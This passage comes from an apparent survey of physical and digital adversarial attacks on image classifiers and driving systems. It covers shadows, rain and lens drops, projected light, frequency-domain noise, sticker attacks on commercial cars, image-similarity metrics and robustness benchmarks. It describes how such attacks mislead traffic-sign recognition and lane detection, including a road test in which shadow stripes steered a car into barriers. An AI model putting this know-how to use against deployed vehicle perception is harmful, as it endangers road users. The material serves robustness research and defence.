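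The attack needs a single strong light source. Under weak light the shadow is faint, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that several light sources also make it hard to cast an effective shadow. Their result for a shadow that moves with the sun comes from a simulation. Etim and Szefer's attack is also digital, with shadows added to Street View pictures of real signs.

### Bright stripes and coloured light

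Sunlight also misled a driver-assistance system in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024). The attack shades an area of the road except for bright stripes, which a lane detector mistakes for lane markings. The researchers tested it at a controlled site on a 2022 Honda Civic running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The car followed the stripes and hit cardboard barriers.

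This is stronger evidence about a whole system than the sign videos, because the software had to find the lane and steer the car. However, it concerns lane detection rather than image classification, and the road test is a demonstration without a success rate. The real lane markings were only 1.6 metres apart, less than the width of the car, so the result may not carry over to a normal road.

The nearest recent physical evidence on image classification is Zhao and colleagues' coloured-light attack from April 2026. They used a flashlight to project coloured triangles onto everyday objects and filmed the scenes for about 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. The light changed the labels CLIP models gave some objects. Models that answer questions about pictures mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control.

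Their large-scale figures come from digital tests. For models released by 2024, the percentage of correct answers to questions about the 300 photographs used in the earlier lighting tests fell as follows.

| Model | Clean pictures | Simulated shadow | Simulated coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 67 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 64 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 44 | 3 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 62 | 15 |

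The digital ranking was a poor guide to which model would fail in front of a camera. In simulation, OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the four CLIP models and EVA-CLIP the least, but in the filmed scenes the attack misled EVA-CLIP in a larger share of frames than OpenAI's CLIP. The physical test used fewer objects and was limited to the colours of the available plastic sheets, so the reversal may be due to chance or to the choice of colour. The camera also stayed still, so the test didn't cover changes in distance or angle.

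Unlike a shadow attack, an attack that adds light works less well in bright surroundings. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) measured this with fluorescent ink on a sign and an ultraviolet lamp. As the surrounding light rose from 200 to 3,000 lux, the rate at which a ResNet-50 misread the sign fell from 100% to 84.12%. The success rate of an attack meant to hide the sign from the detector YOLOv3 fell from 91.59% to 31.48%. Sunny afternoons are much brighter than 3,000 lux; a separate study of signs measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Zhao and colleagues' flashlight attack is presumably also weaker in bright light outdoors.

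### Photographs through wet glass

To compare with real water, Liu and colleagues sprayed drops at random on a sheet of glass in front of a camera. They showed clean pictures on a computer screen and filmed each one for five seconds while moving and turning the glass. They counted an attack as a success if the classifier misread at least one frame.

They then repeated the test on networks trained with AdvRD's simulated drops. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns show the relative reduction in the rate after training, for real and simulated drops.

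| Pictures | Real drops, ordinary training | Real drops, AdvRD training | Reduction, real drops | Reduction, simulated drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-type pictures | 92 | 69 | 25 | 55 |
| Chinese road signs | 54 | 27 | 50 | 75 |
| German road signs | 59 | 37 | 37 | 65 |

The 92% is the share of pictures that the classifier misread through wet glass in at least one frame, not the share of frames it misread. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second, the classifier had 150 chances to misread each picture. If the frames were independent, a classifier that misread only 1.7% of them would fail at least once on 92% of pictures. Real frames resemble one another, so the true error rate per frame was probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

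The test also lacks a comparison with dry glass. Filming a screen changes colours and fine detail even without water, and the ResNet-50 used for the first row already misclassified about a quarter of clean pictures, so some of the failures may not have been caused by the drops. In the five examples that Liu and colleagues show, the network's confidence in the wrong road sign ranged from 22.3% to 78.9%, so a system that ignores low-confidence predictions might avoid some of these errors.

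Nobody optimised the real drops, so the experiment shows that ordinary water on glass can cause errors, but not that an attacker can reproduce a chosen AdvRD pattern. Training on simulated drops helped against real ones on all three sets of pictures, so the simulation evidently captures something about real drops that affects classifiers. The smaller reductions for real drops suggest that it misses other things, although part of the difference may come from counting a single misclassified frame as a successful attack.

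### The watering-can demonstration

Zhai and colleagues tried to recreate their optimised rain with a watering can and an electric fan, adjusting the amount and direction of the water to resemble the simulation. They then ran Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on photographs of the result. Both the simulated and the real water caused detection errors in the examples they show.

Zhai and colleagues report no number of attempts or success rate for this illustration, and they didn't test an image classifier in this way. They also don't show whether water without the adjustments would have fooled the detector.

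The water could reproduce only part of the digital attack. With a can and a fan, Zhai and colleagues could control little more than how much water fell and in which direction. They couldn't control the brightness and smoothness of the streaks, and they concede that the real and simulated rain didn't look very similar. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the attack's high digital success rate would hold outdoors. They say they aim only to show that it's possible to simulate rain that defeats a network, not to control natural rain.

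### Cars on the market

Researchers have tested physical attacks on commercial cars, but mostly with printed signs and stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. To test whether such results hold more widely, Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced three sticker attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024 (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024).

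Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Published transfer rates predicted these results poorly. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

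Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if it was then out of sight for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, its average success rate is 90%, but its chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 35%. The same memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a false sign, because one success may be enough.

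In the indoor test of the 35 sign, the classifier read 5 of 100 frames correctly, and a car that stores sign readings might keep the correct one. A single bad frame through wet glass might also matter if the car stored the error. The shortest view that Wang and colleagues tested was one second, so their results don't show what happens with only a few frames. They also drove at only 5 mph and didn't test shadows or rain.

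None of these studies reports a shadow, rain or frequency attack on a deployed system outside a researcher's own test. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the studies were experiments and didn't survey incidents. A camera failure in a storm isn't an attack, since nobody altered the input on purpose. The randomly sprayed glass is closer to such an accident than to an attack. After a real error, the picture alone might not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack, because a tree and a piece of cardboard can cast the same shadow.

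## What makes the altered images look natural

Researchers often use "natural", "stealthy" and "imperceptible" interchangeably to describe their altered images, but these words cover three claims that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish. A change can be indistinguishable, meaning people cannot see it; non-suspicious, meaning people take it for something ordinary; or content-preserving, meaning people still give the image the correct label.

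How natural an altered image looks is separate from what people recognize in it. Rain dense enough to hide a dog may look ordinary, while a pink triangle on a stop sign looks strange but leaves the sign readable. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people judged signs meant to look like a stop sign to a classifier but not to a person. For one attack, which put the word STOP on the sign, 63% of participants found the result realistic, but the attack failed because 68% read it as a stop sign.

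Most frequency attacks are designed to make changes that can't be seen, but low-frequency noise at 16/255 is visible, so it can at best meet the two weaker standards. Shadow and rain attacks are designed to meet only those. Zhong and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their formal statement of the problem requires an "imperceptible enough" change, although a shadow that more than halves a sign's lightness is easy to see. They argue instead that lasers and projected patterns attract attention, while shadows are too common to do so.

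### What each natural feature costs the attacker

A frequency attack can hide its changes in texture, where a viewer is less likely to notice them. A simulated shadow looks plausible because it has a simple outline and darkens the surface without changing its colour much. Rain streaks look plausible when they all run the same way, as they do in a steady wind. Zhai and colleagues point out that some collections of synthetic rain look unrealistic because the streaks run in irregular directions or resemble snow.

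Each feature comes from a constraint on the attack. The table shows how much each constraint lowers the attack's success rate, in percentage points. The texture figures come from Wang and colleagues, whose 2020 attack sets visibility limits based on each picture's texture.

| Feature | Constraint | Looser alternative | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes hidden in texture | A limit for each frequency in each block | One cap for all pixels | 5 to 12 on ordinary networks, but a gain of 9 to 14 on networks trained on attacked images |
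| Shadow keeps its colour | Only lightness changes | None tested | Not measured |
| Shadow has a simple outline | Three sides | Nine sides | 1.6 on US signs, 6.8 on German signs |
| Shadow has an average darkness | k = 0.43 | k = 0.20 | 1.8 on US signs, 6.9 on German signs |
| Streaks share a direction | One shift for all drops | None tested | Not measured |
| Streaks are short | Shift of at most 0.2 | At most 0.3 | 0.6 |
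| Streaks are sparse | Drops on at most 0.5% of pixels | At most 2% | 1.3 |
| Streaks are faint | Weight of at most 0.3 | At most 0.5 | 1.3 |

Limiting the rain to keep it realistic appears to reduce the attack's success rate very little, but this is partly because the attack is so strong. With the default limits, it fooled Inception v3 on 98.6% of pictures, so looser limits could add at most 1.4 points. The same limits might reduce success far more against a network whose gradients the attacker can't access.

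Keeping a shadow's colour may make the attack much less effective. This effect has not been measured, but the small coloured triangles used by Zhao and colleagues misled CLIP models much more often than shadows did.

### Why a shadow scores badly

Instead of asking people, researchers often compute how similar the altered image is to the original. Three scores are common:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared pixel change, and a higher value means a closer match.
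- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a neural network finds in the two pictures, and equals 0 for identical ones.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the formula for LPIPS, which weights the features to match human judgements of similarity. For pixel values up to 255, PSNR in decibels is

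$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared pixel change. Take a plain grey picture with the value 180 and cast a shadow with k = 0.43 over a quarter of it. The shaded pixels drop to about 74, a change of 106 levels. The mean squared change is 106² / 4, or 2,809, which gives a PSNR of 13.6 decibels. Noise that moves every pixel up or down by 53 levels gives exactly the same score, but it covers the whole picture in heavy grain. Noise of 16 levels scores 24.0, so by this measure the shadow is much worse than a typical noise attack.

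A shadow looks more natural to a viewer than strong noise because it darkens neighbouring points together. Wang and colleagues explain that people are more sensitive to a point's brightness relative to its surroundings than to its absolute brightness. A digit that is half as bright as its background stays half as bright in the shade, while strong noise breaks up both the digit and the background.

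SSIM captures some of this. Inside the shadow its structure part stays at 1, because the pattern is unchanged. If we compute the score on lightness and ignore the small constants in the formula, the brightness and contrast parts both fall to

$$\frac{2k}{1+k^2}=\frac{0.86}{1.185}=0.73$$

Their product is 0.53, so with a quarter of the picture in shadow, the average SSIM is about 0.88. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a similar mean, 0.892, for noise limited to 8 levels. The shadow therefore scores about the same as heavy grain on PSNR, but about the same as faint noise on SSIM.

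The average also depends on how much unshaded background the picture includes. *IAP* (2025), a study of attacks confined to a patch, deals with this by scoring both the whole image and the attacked region. For this shadow, the regional score would stay at 0.53 regardless of how much background the picture included.

LPIPS follows human judgements better, but it still measures similarity to the original, and a shaded sign looks different from an unshaded one. The study with the SSIM of 0.892 reported a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for its attack. Trimming two pixels from a picture and resizing it gave a slightly higher score of 0.074, although the result wouldn't look suspicious. The researchers did not claim that their noise was invisible, since close inspection revealed it in a minority of pictures.

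The scores can also differ from what people see, or from one another. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than the attack despite leaving significant artefacts. Two versions of the attack both had an SSIM of about 0.96 but LPIPS values of 0.24 and 0.38.

An attacker who optimises for a good score on a similarity measure may simply exploit the measure's faults. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes PGD-like attacks on such measures, in which a small change to a reference picture alters which of two other pictures is rated more similar to it. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports improved LPIPS scores but notes that they don't directly show that people notice the changes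 less.

### Frequency changes beside the original

Wang and colleagues tested how noticeable the changes were by showing ten volunteers each altered picture with its original for two seconds. The volunteers rated 50 randomly chosen pictures from each attack on a scale from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The study compared attacks with roughly equal average success rates.

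| Attack | No visibility limits | Limits on pixels | Limits on frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.79 | 2.88 | 3.79 |
| Momentum | 2.12 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Momentum with varied inputs | 2.15 | 3.15 | 3.58 |

The frequency limits clearly made the attacks less visible than their rivals at these strengths, but volunteers could still see the changes. Even the best average score was below 4, which stood for "slight perceptual distortion". Wang and colleagues describe their frequency attacks as almost imperceptible, but their volunteers on average saw more than slight distortion.

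In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which people try to tell altered pictures from originals. If the two are indistinguishable, people should do no better than chance.

### How realistic people found the rain

Zhai and colleagues asked 30 students, aged 20 to 34, to rate 60 rainy pictures on a five-point scale. Ten pictures had the optimised rain, and fifty came from five sets of synthetic rain. Four of these sets were made for training rain-removal networks, and the fifth used a physical simulation of falling drops. The optimised rain and the physics-based rain received similarly high ratings, higher than the other four sets.

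This is useful evidence that optimising the streaks needn't make them look artificial. However, none of the six sets contained photographs of real rain, so the students' ratings could show only that the attack matched a good simulation. Each set had only ten pictures, presumably of different scenes, so an attractive or convincing scene could have raised a set's rating. Zhai and colleagues found the physics-based rain more realistic than their own in the examples they compared, because it accounts for the light in the scene.

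The students rated how realistic the pictures looked but did not name the objects in them, so the study supports the claim that the rain is non-suspicious but not that it is content-preserving.

### What the shadow studies asked people

Zhong and colleagues support their claim of stealth by showing simulated shadows alongside photographs of real shadows on signs. They did not run a study in which people rated the images. They also relied on their own judgement when they rejected shapes with many sides as unnatural.

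In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 participants rated ten groups of pictures for realism on a five-point scale. Each group had a real traffic sign and versions altered by a shadow attack, a laser attack and the paper's own attack, which imitates natural damage to signs. The order was random, and participants didn't know which method had produced which picture.

This test was better controlled than the rain study because it included real signs. The imitation damage scored close to the real signs. The differences between methods were too large to be due to chance, but that overall result doesn't establish how shadows compare with real signs. Participants also saw each altered sign in a group with the real one, which makes any change stand out.

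A driver sees only one version of a sign. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) came closer to this situation by showing 130 online participants altered pictures one at a time and asking whether each was "natural and realistic". They accepted 19.0% of pictures with a conspicuous adversarial patch, 77.3% of those with PGD noise of up to 16 levels and 80.7% of those with a large change disguised as a natural style. The gap between the last two is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The test also included no unaltered photographs, so there is no baseline to compare these rates with.

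### AdvRD and IFAP without raters

Liu and colleagues say that their simulated lens drops look like real ones both to people and by a statistical measure. For people, they offer only example pictures. Their statistical measure is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures by the features that a network finds in them:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

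$m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe how the features vary. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 5 and 6 and the standard deviations are 2 and 3, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A set can therefore get a good FID even if some of its pictures look absurd, as long as its average and variation are close to those of the other set.

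Liu and colleagues split their photographs of wet glass at random into two halves. The FID between the real drops in the two halves was 33.28. When they replaced one half with simulated drops on the same scenes, the FID was 34.03, or 1.023 times as high, averaged over ten splits. Training the generator to be more damaging raised this ratio to as much as 1.180.

The test behind the 1.023 ratio has no comparison with dry glass. Much of the distance between the halves may come from their different scenes. If pictures without drops scored 36, for example, a score of 34.03 would be little evidence that the drops look real. The generator had also trained on the same collection of photographs, and the test didn't use the ImageNet pictures or road signs that the attack later altered.

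Liu and colleagues also write that earlier simulated rain and haze often look unnatural. This seems to conflict with the students' ratings of Zhai and colleagues' rain, and nobody has asked people to compare the two attacks.

The tests of IFAP, the spectrum-matching attack, used images of house numbers, general objects, terrain and fabrics. Doshisha University says the noise matches human perception better but describes no test with viewers.

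IFAP does well on the Freq_Cossim score by design. The score has a further weakness if it is an ordinary cosine, as its name suggests, because it then doesn't depend on the strength of the noise. For the four-pixel row with coefficients 30, −9.24, 0 and 3.83, noise with coefficients 3, −0.92, 0 and 0.38 would score almost exactly 1. Noise ten times as strong would score the same, although it would double the brightness of every pixel.

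### Purpose, motion, glances and labels

People who know they are judging realism look for flaws. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* avoided this by telling its 60 participants that the study was about driving videos in different weather. They watched simulated drives while software recorded their key presses and the timing. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what they thought the study was about and excluded those who had guessed correctly. The study tested shadows that mislead lane detectors, but its design would work equally well for traffic signs and rain.

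Motion could expose an attack that looks convincing in a still picture. Zhai and colleagues optimise the rain streaks separately for each photograph. In a video, streaks that stayed in place would look more like scratches on the lens than rain, and streaks that changed direction with every frame would look just as wrong. Drops on the lens and shadows can stay still, but a wider view might show that nothing nearby could be casting the shadow.

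How long people look also matters. Showing them the altered image beside the original for two seconds is a strict test of whether they notice a change. A driver at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time and may look at the sign for only part of it. A shorter look makes an odd shadow easier to miss but a darkened number harder to read.

The most important missing test is to ask people what the altered pictures show. Liu and colleagues judge from their examples that objects behind the drops remain complete and clear. Zhong and colleagues count every misread sign as a success without checking that people can still read it. If a classifier misreads 98 of 100 shaded signs and people misread 10 of the same 100, only 88 to 90 are true adversarial examples. This correction would probably be largest for the darkest shadows and the heaviest rain, where the reported success rates are highest.

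## Benchmarks of robust models against attacks they were not trained for

Researchers who publish an attack usually choose which defended models to test and how strong to make the attack, so their results seldom allow a fair comparison of defences. A benchmark uses the same attacks, at fixed strengths, on many models. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unforeseen attacks, which are types of attack that the defender left out of training. The 2020 revision reports tests of eight attacks on 48 adversarially trained networks, using 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the main results.

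Three of the eight attacks have Lp budgets (L∞, L2 and L1, where L1 caps the sum of all the pixel changes). A fourth, Elastic, warps the picture. Kang and colleagues designed the other four, JPEG, Gabor, Fog and Snow.

### The JPEG, Gabor, fog and snow attacks

The JPEG attack converts the image into DCT coefficients block by block, as JPEG compression does. PGD then searches for a damaging change to the coefficients within an L∞ limit, and the attack rounds the result and converts it back into pixels. Gradients can't pass through ordinary rounding, so Kang and colleagues used a differentiable version based on earlier work.

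A limit on each DCT coefficient does not limit each pixel by the same amount. With a limit of 2, an attacker can raise all four coefficients of a four-pixel row by 2, which changes the pixels by 3.85, −0.77, 0.77 and 0.15. The largest pixel change is almost twice the coefficient limit, though the L2 norm of the change is 4 in both forms. In a block of 8 × 8 pixels, a single pixel can change by up to about seven times the limit, ignoring rounding.

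Gabor noise consists of many small striped patches, and the attack adjusts properties such as the direction of the stripes and the range of frequencies they contain. The fog attack misleads the classifier by optimising the parameters of the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw random clouds. The algorithm fills a grid by averaging neighbouring values and adding random offsets that shrink at finer scales. The snow attack places flakes at random and optimises their brightness and direction.

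Kang and colleagues report that random versions of these four attacks had little effect on classifiers. Optimised snowflakes were fainter than random ones but affected the classifiers more.

The benchmark has no rain or shadow attack. Its snow attack is a fair substitute for rain streaks, since both add small bright marks and tune their brightness and direction, though Zhai and colleagues' streaks all run in the same direction and the snowflakes fall at different angles. Snow is a poor substitute for drops on a lens, which blur and bend whatever is behind them.

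Fog is also a poor substitute for a shadow. If two points on a sign have lightness 70 and 35, the first is still twice as light as the second in shadow. Fog that mixes each point half and half with white (lightness 100) raises them to 85 and 67.5, so the first is only 1.26 times as light. The shadow also has a sharp border, which fog lacks. A model that resists one could therefore fail under the other.

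### Scoring a model against specialists

Since the strengths of different attacks have no common unit, Kang and colleagues compare each model with networks trained on the attack in question. For an attack $A$ of size $\varepsilon$, the reference accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best that adversarial training against $A$ achieved in their experiments. The score for a model $M$, called UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), adds up the results at six sizes:

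$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model's accuracy is 80%, 70%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% as the attack gets stronger, for a total of 240. The reference accuracies are 85%, 82%, 78%, 68%, 50% and 25%, for a total of 388. The UAR is 100 × 240 / 388, or 61.9. A score of 100 would mean that the model did as well overall as the models trained against the attack, which also misclassify many images.

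The sum can hide very low accuracy under strong attacks. A model with 80% accuracy at the three smallest sizes and 0% at the three largest would also score 61.9. The reference accuracies also vary considerably between attacks, as these ImageNet figures show.

| Attack | Reference accuracy at the smallest size (%) | At the largest size (%) | Sum over six sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 85.0 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
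| Gabor | 84.0 | 14.6 | 369.1 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Snow | 84.0 | 41.2 | 409.1 |

Even the thickest fog left a specialist with 64.7% accuracy, so fog is fairly easy to resist for a defender who trains on it.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR across the L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks. It leaves out L∞ and L2 because defenders commonly train on those. In every test the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would resist an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

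### L∞ training, L2 training and AugMix

The table gives results for ResNet-50s trained on the 100 classes. The training limits are in brightness levels, and an L2 limit of 2,400 equals changing each pixel value by about 6 levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR for the L∞ attack | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
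| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, limit 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| Both, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the L∞ training limit from 4 to 16 made the network more robust to the L∞ attack and less robust to the others. Someone who tested only with L∞ would have chosen the network with the lower mUAR. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L∞ training fits the network to one kind of change and weakens it against others.

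L2 training did better than L∞ training on the unforeseen attacks. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained with an L2 limit of 1,200 had both higher clean accuracy and a higher mUAR than the one trained with an L∞ limit of 8. Training on L2 and L∞ attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained against a particular attack scored above 80 against it, and often above 90.

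L2 adversarial training substantially improved scores on every attack except fog. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes a model depend more on the low-frequency variation that fog disturbs.

Kang and colleagues also tested networks trained without adversarial images. These networks were trained on all 1,000 classes, but their predictions in the test were limited to the 100, so their baseline differs slightly from the one above.

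| Network | JPEG | Gabor | Fog | Snow | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 1.8 | 5.2 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 1.8 | 11.1 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion training images | 1.9 | 8.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, roughly doubled the scores for fog, snow and Gabor noise. Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to small areas of the training images, helped mainly with fog. Neither method helped against the JPEG attack. All five networks did about as well against it as guessing among 100 classes, which gives 1% accuracy at each of the six sizes and therefore a JPEG score of 100 × 6 / 356.2, or 1.7. AugMix had failed in much the same way against MUFIA.

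### The 2023 version

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the 2019 paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The new version has nineteen attacks outside the Lp budgets, eighteen of them described there as new. Its main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight medium-strength "core" attacks, without dividing by a reference. UA2 can't be compared with mUAR because the new version uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

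JPEG, Gabor, Snow and Elastic are still core attacks. Of the other four, one overlays wood-like rings, one shifts the colours in horizontal bars, one turns parts of the picture into coarse blocks, and one covers it with coloured polygons. Fog, the attack that L2 training had failed to help against, is now one of the eleven extra attacks, so UA2 excludes it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained at large scale without human labels. ConvNeXt is a family of recent convolutional networks.

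| Model | Clean | JPEG | Gabor | Snow | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 39.7 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.1 | 39.0 | 12.8 | 30.2 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8 | 52.6 | 19.5 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
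| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, extra pretraining data | 87.3 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 14.2 | 27.7 |

Large models without adversarial training did best against Gabor noise, while adversarially trained models did best against JPEG and snow. ConvNeXt-V2-large has nearly twice the average score (UA2) of the L∞-trained ResNet-50, yet it classified no images correctly under the JPEG attack and only 4.0% under snow. For a defender concerned about rain or frequency attacks, the scores for individual attacks are more useful than the average.

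Among the ResNet-50s, L2 training gave much better protection against JPEG than L∞ training. This may be because a limit on DCT coefficients allows large changes to single pixels but still caps the L2 size of the perturbation. L∞ training isn't always weak against this attack, since the L∞-trained ViT-base reached 52.6%. That model differs from the ResNet-50 in both architecture and training limit, so we can't tell from the table which difference explains its score. The JPEG scores only partly fill a gap in the 2019 experiments of Sharma and colleagues, who tested no PGD-trained ImageNet model, because the JPEG attack isn't confined to low frequencies.

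#### A stronger search against DINOv2

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table, but it may be less robust than that score suggests. Under ordinary PGD, DINOv2 ViT-large had 16.7% accuracy with an L∞ limit of 2/255 and 14.4% with a limit of 8/255. Such a small drop when the limit quadruples suggests that PGD is failing to find images that would fool the model. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to stronger searches from AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every limit. The same change lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3 to 6 points.

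The core attacks also use PGD, applied to settings such as the brightness of each snowflake. A stronger search might therefore lower DINOv2's scores for JPEG, Gabor and snow, perhaps by a lot. The adversarially trained models' scores seem less likely to drop, because PGD had already found most of their weaknesses under L∞.

#### Whether people can still name the subject

Kaufmann and colleagues had people label pictures attacked at the benchmark's medium strength, a test that the rain and shadow studies mostly lacked. Four people chose a label for each picture from a list, and the majority choice was used. They could also mark a picture as too corrupted to label.

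People correctly classified 95.4% of clean pictures, 93.4% of those with the JPEG attack, 93.4% of those with Gabor noise and 90.0% of those with snow. Snow reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.1%, so lost image content can explain only a small part of the models' errors. People chose their answers from a list, which is easier than naming a subject unaided, so the study may understate how much harder the attacks made the pictures to recognize.

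#### Untuned and transferred snow

Kaufmann and colleagues also measured accuracy with random settings for each attack, then used images tuned on a ResNet-50 to attack other networks. These transfer tests used 1,000 images and apparently weaker attacks than those in the main table. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Target | Clean | Random snow | Transferred snow | Random JPEG change | Transferred JPEG change |
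|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.5 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 82.2 | 77.1 |
| Swin-small, L∞ training | 71.1 | 71.7 | 48.4 | 71.6 | 70.9 |

Random snow barely lowered accuracy, but tuned snow lowered it by 16 to 23 points on networks the attacker had no access to. The random flakes may have been fainter than the tuned ones, so part of this gap may be due to heavier snow rather than tuning. For rain, Zhai and colleagues found instead that untuned streaks caused most of the errors on other networks.

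L∞ training almost eliminated the damage from the transferred JPEG attack, but snow lowered the accuracy of the L∞-trained Swin-small as much as that of the undefended ViT-small. This suggests that PGD-style training has the same weakness to snow that ensemble training had to transferred streaks, though the three target models also differ in architecture.

The polygon attack, Kaleidoscope, most resembles a shadow or a triangle of coloured light. Even with random settings, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3% and that of the L∞-trained Swin-small from 71.1% to 10.2%. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny's accuracy was still 60.7%. The polygons cover the picture with colour instead of only darkening it, so these figures don't predict accuracy under shadows. But because random settings alone can lower accuracy this much, a shadow experiment needs a control with random placement.

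An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy over the eight core attacks with random settings, and the L2-trained one averaged 43.2%. With optimised settings, the ordinary network averaged 1.6% and the L2-trained one 13.9%. The L2-trained network scored lower under random settings mostly because its clean accuracy was lower. It lost 13 points from its clean score, while the ordinary network lost 21.

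#### Defences beyond Lp training

Some combinations of methods did better than Lp training alone. The table gives UA2 on CIFAR-10, where training takes less compute. PixMix alters training images at random, and the meta noise generator learns which perturbations to train on so that a model resists several Lp attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 95.1 | 15.0 |
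| L∞ (8/255) | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞ (8/255) with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Meta noise generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L∞ (4/255) with a thousand times more images, made by a diffusion model | 92.4 | 51.5 |

Adding PixMix to L∞ training raised both scores, including clean accuracy, which adversarial defences normally reduce. Kaufmann and colleagues say the meta noise generator raised accuracy to 51.1%, from 21.4% for the best Lp-trained model. But their detailed results include an L∞-trained model with 39.8%, so the gain is 11.3 points.

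### Perceptual adversarial training

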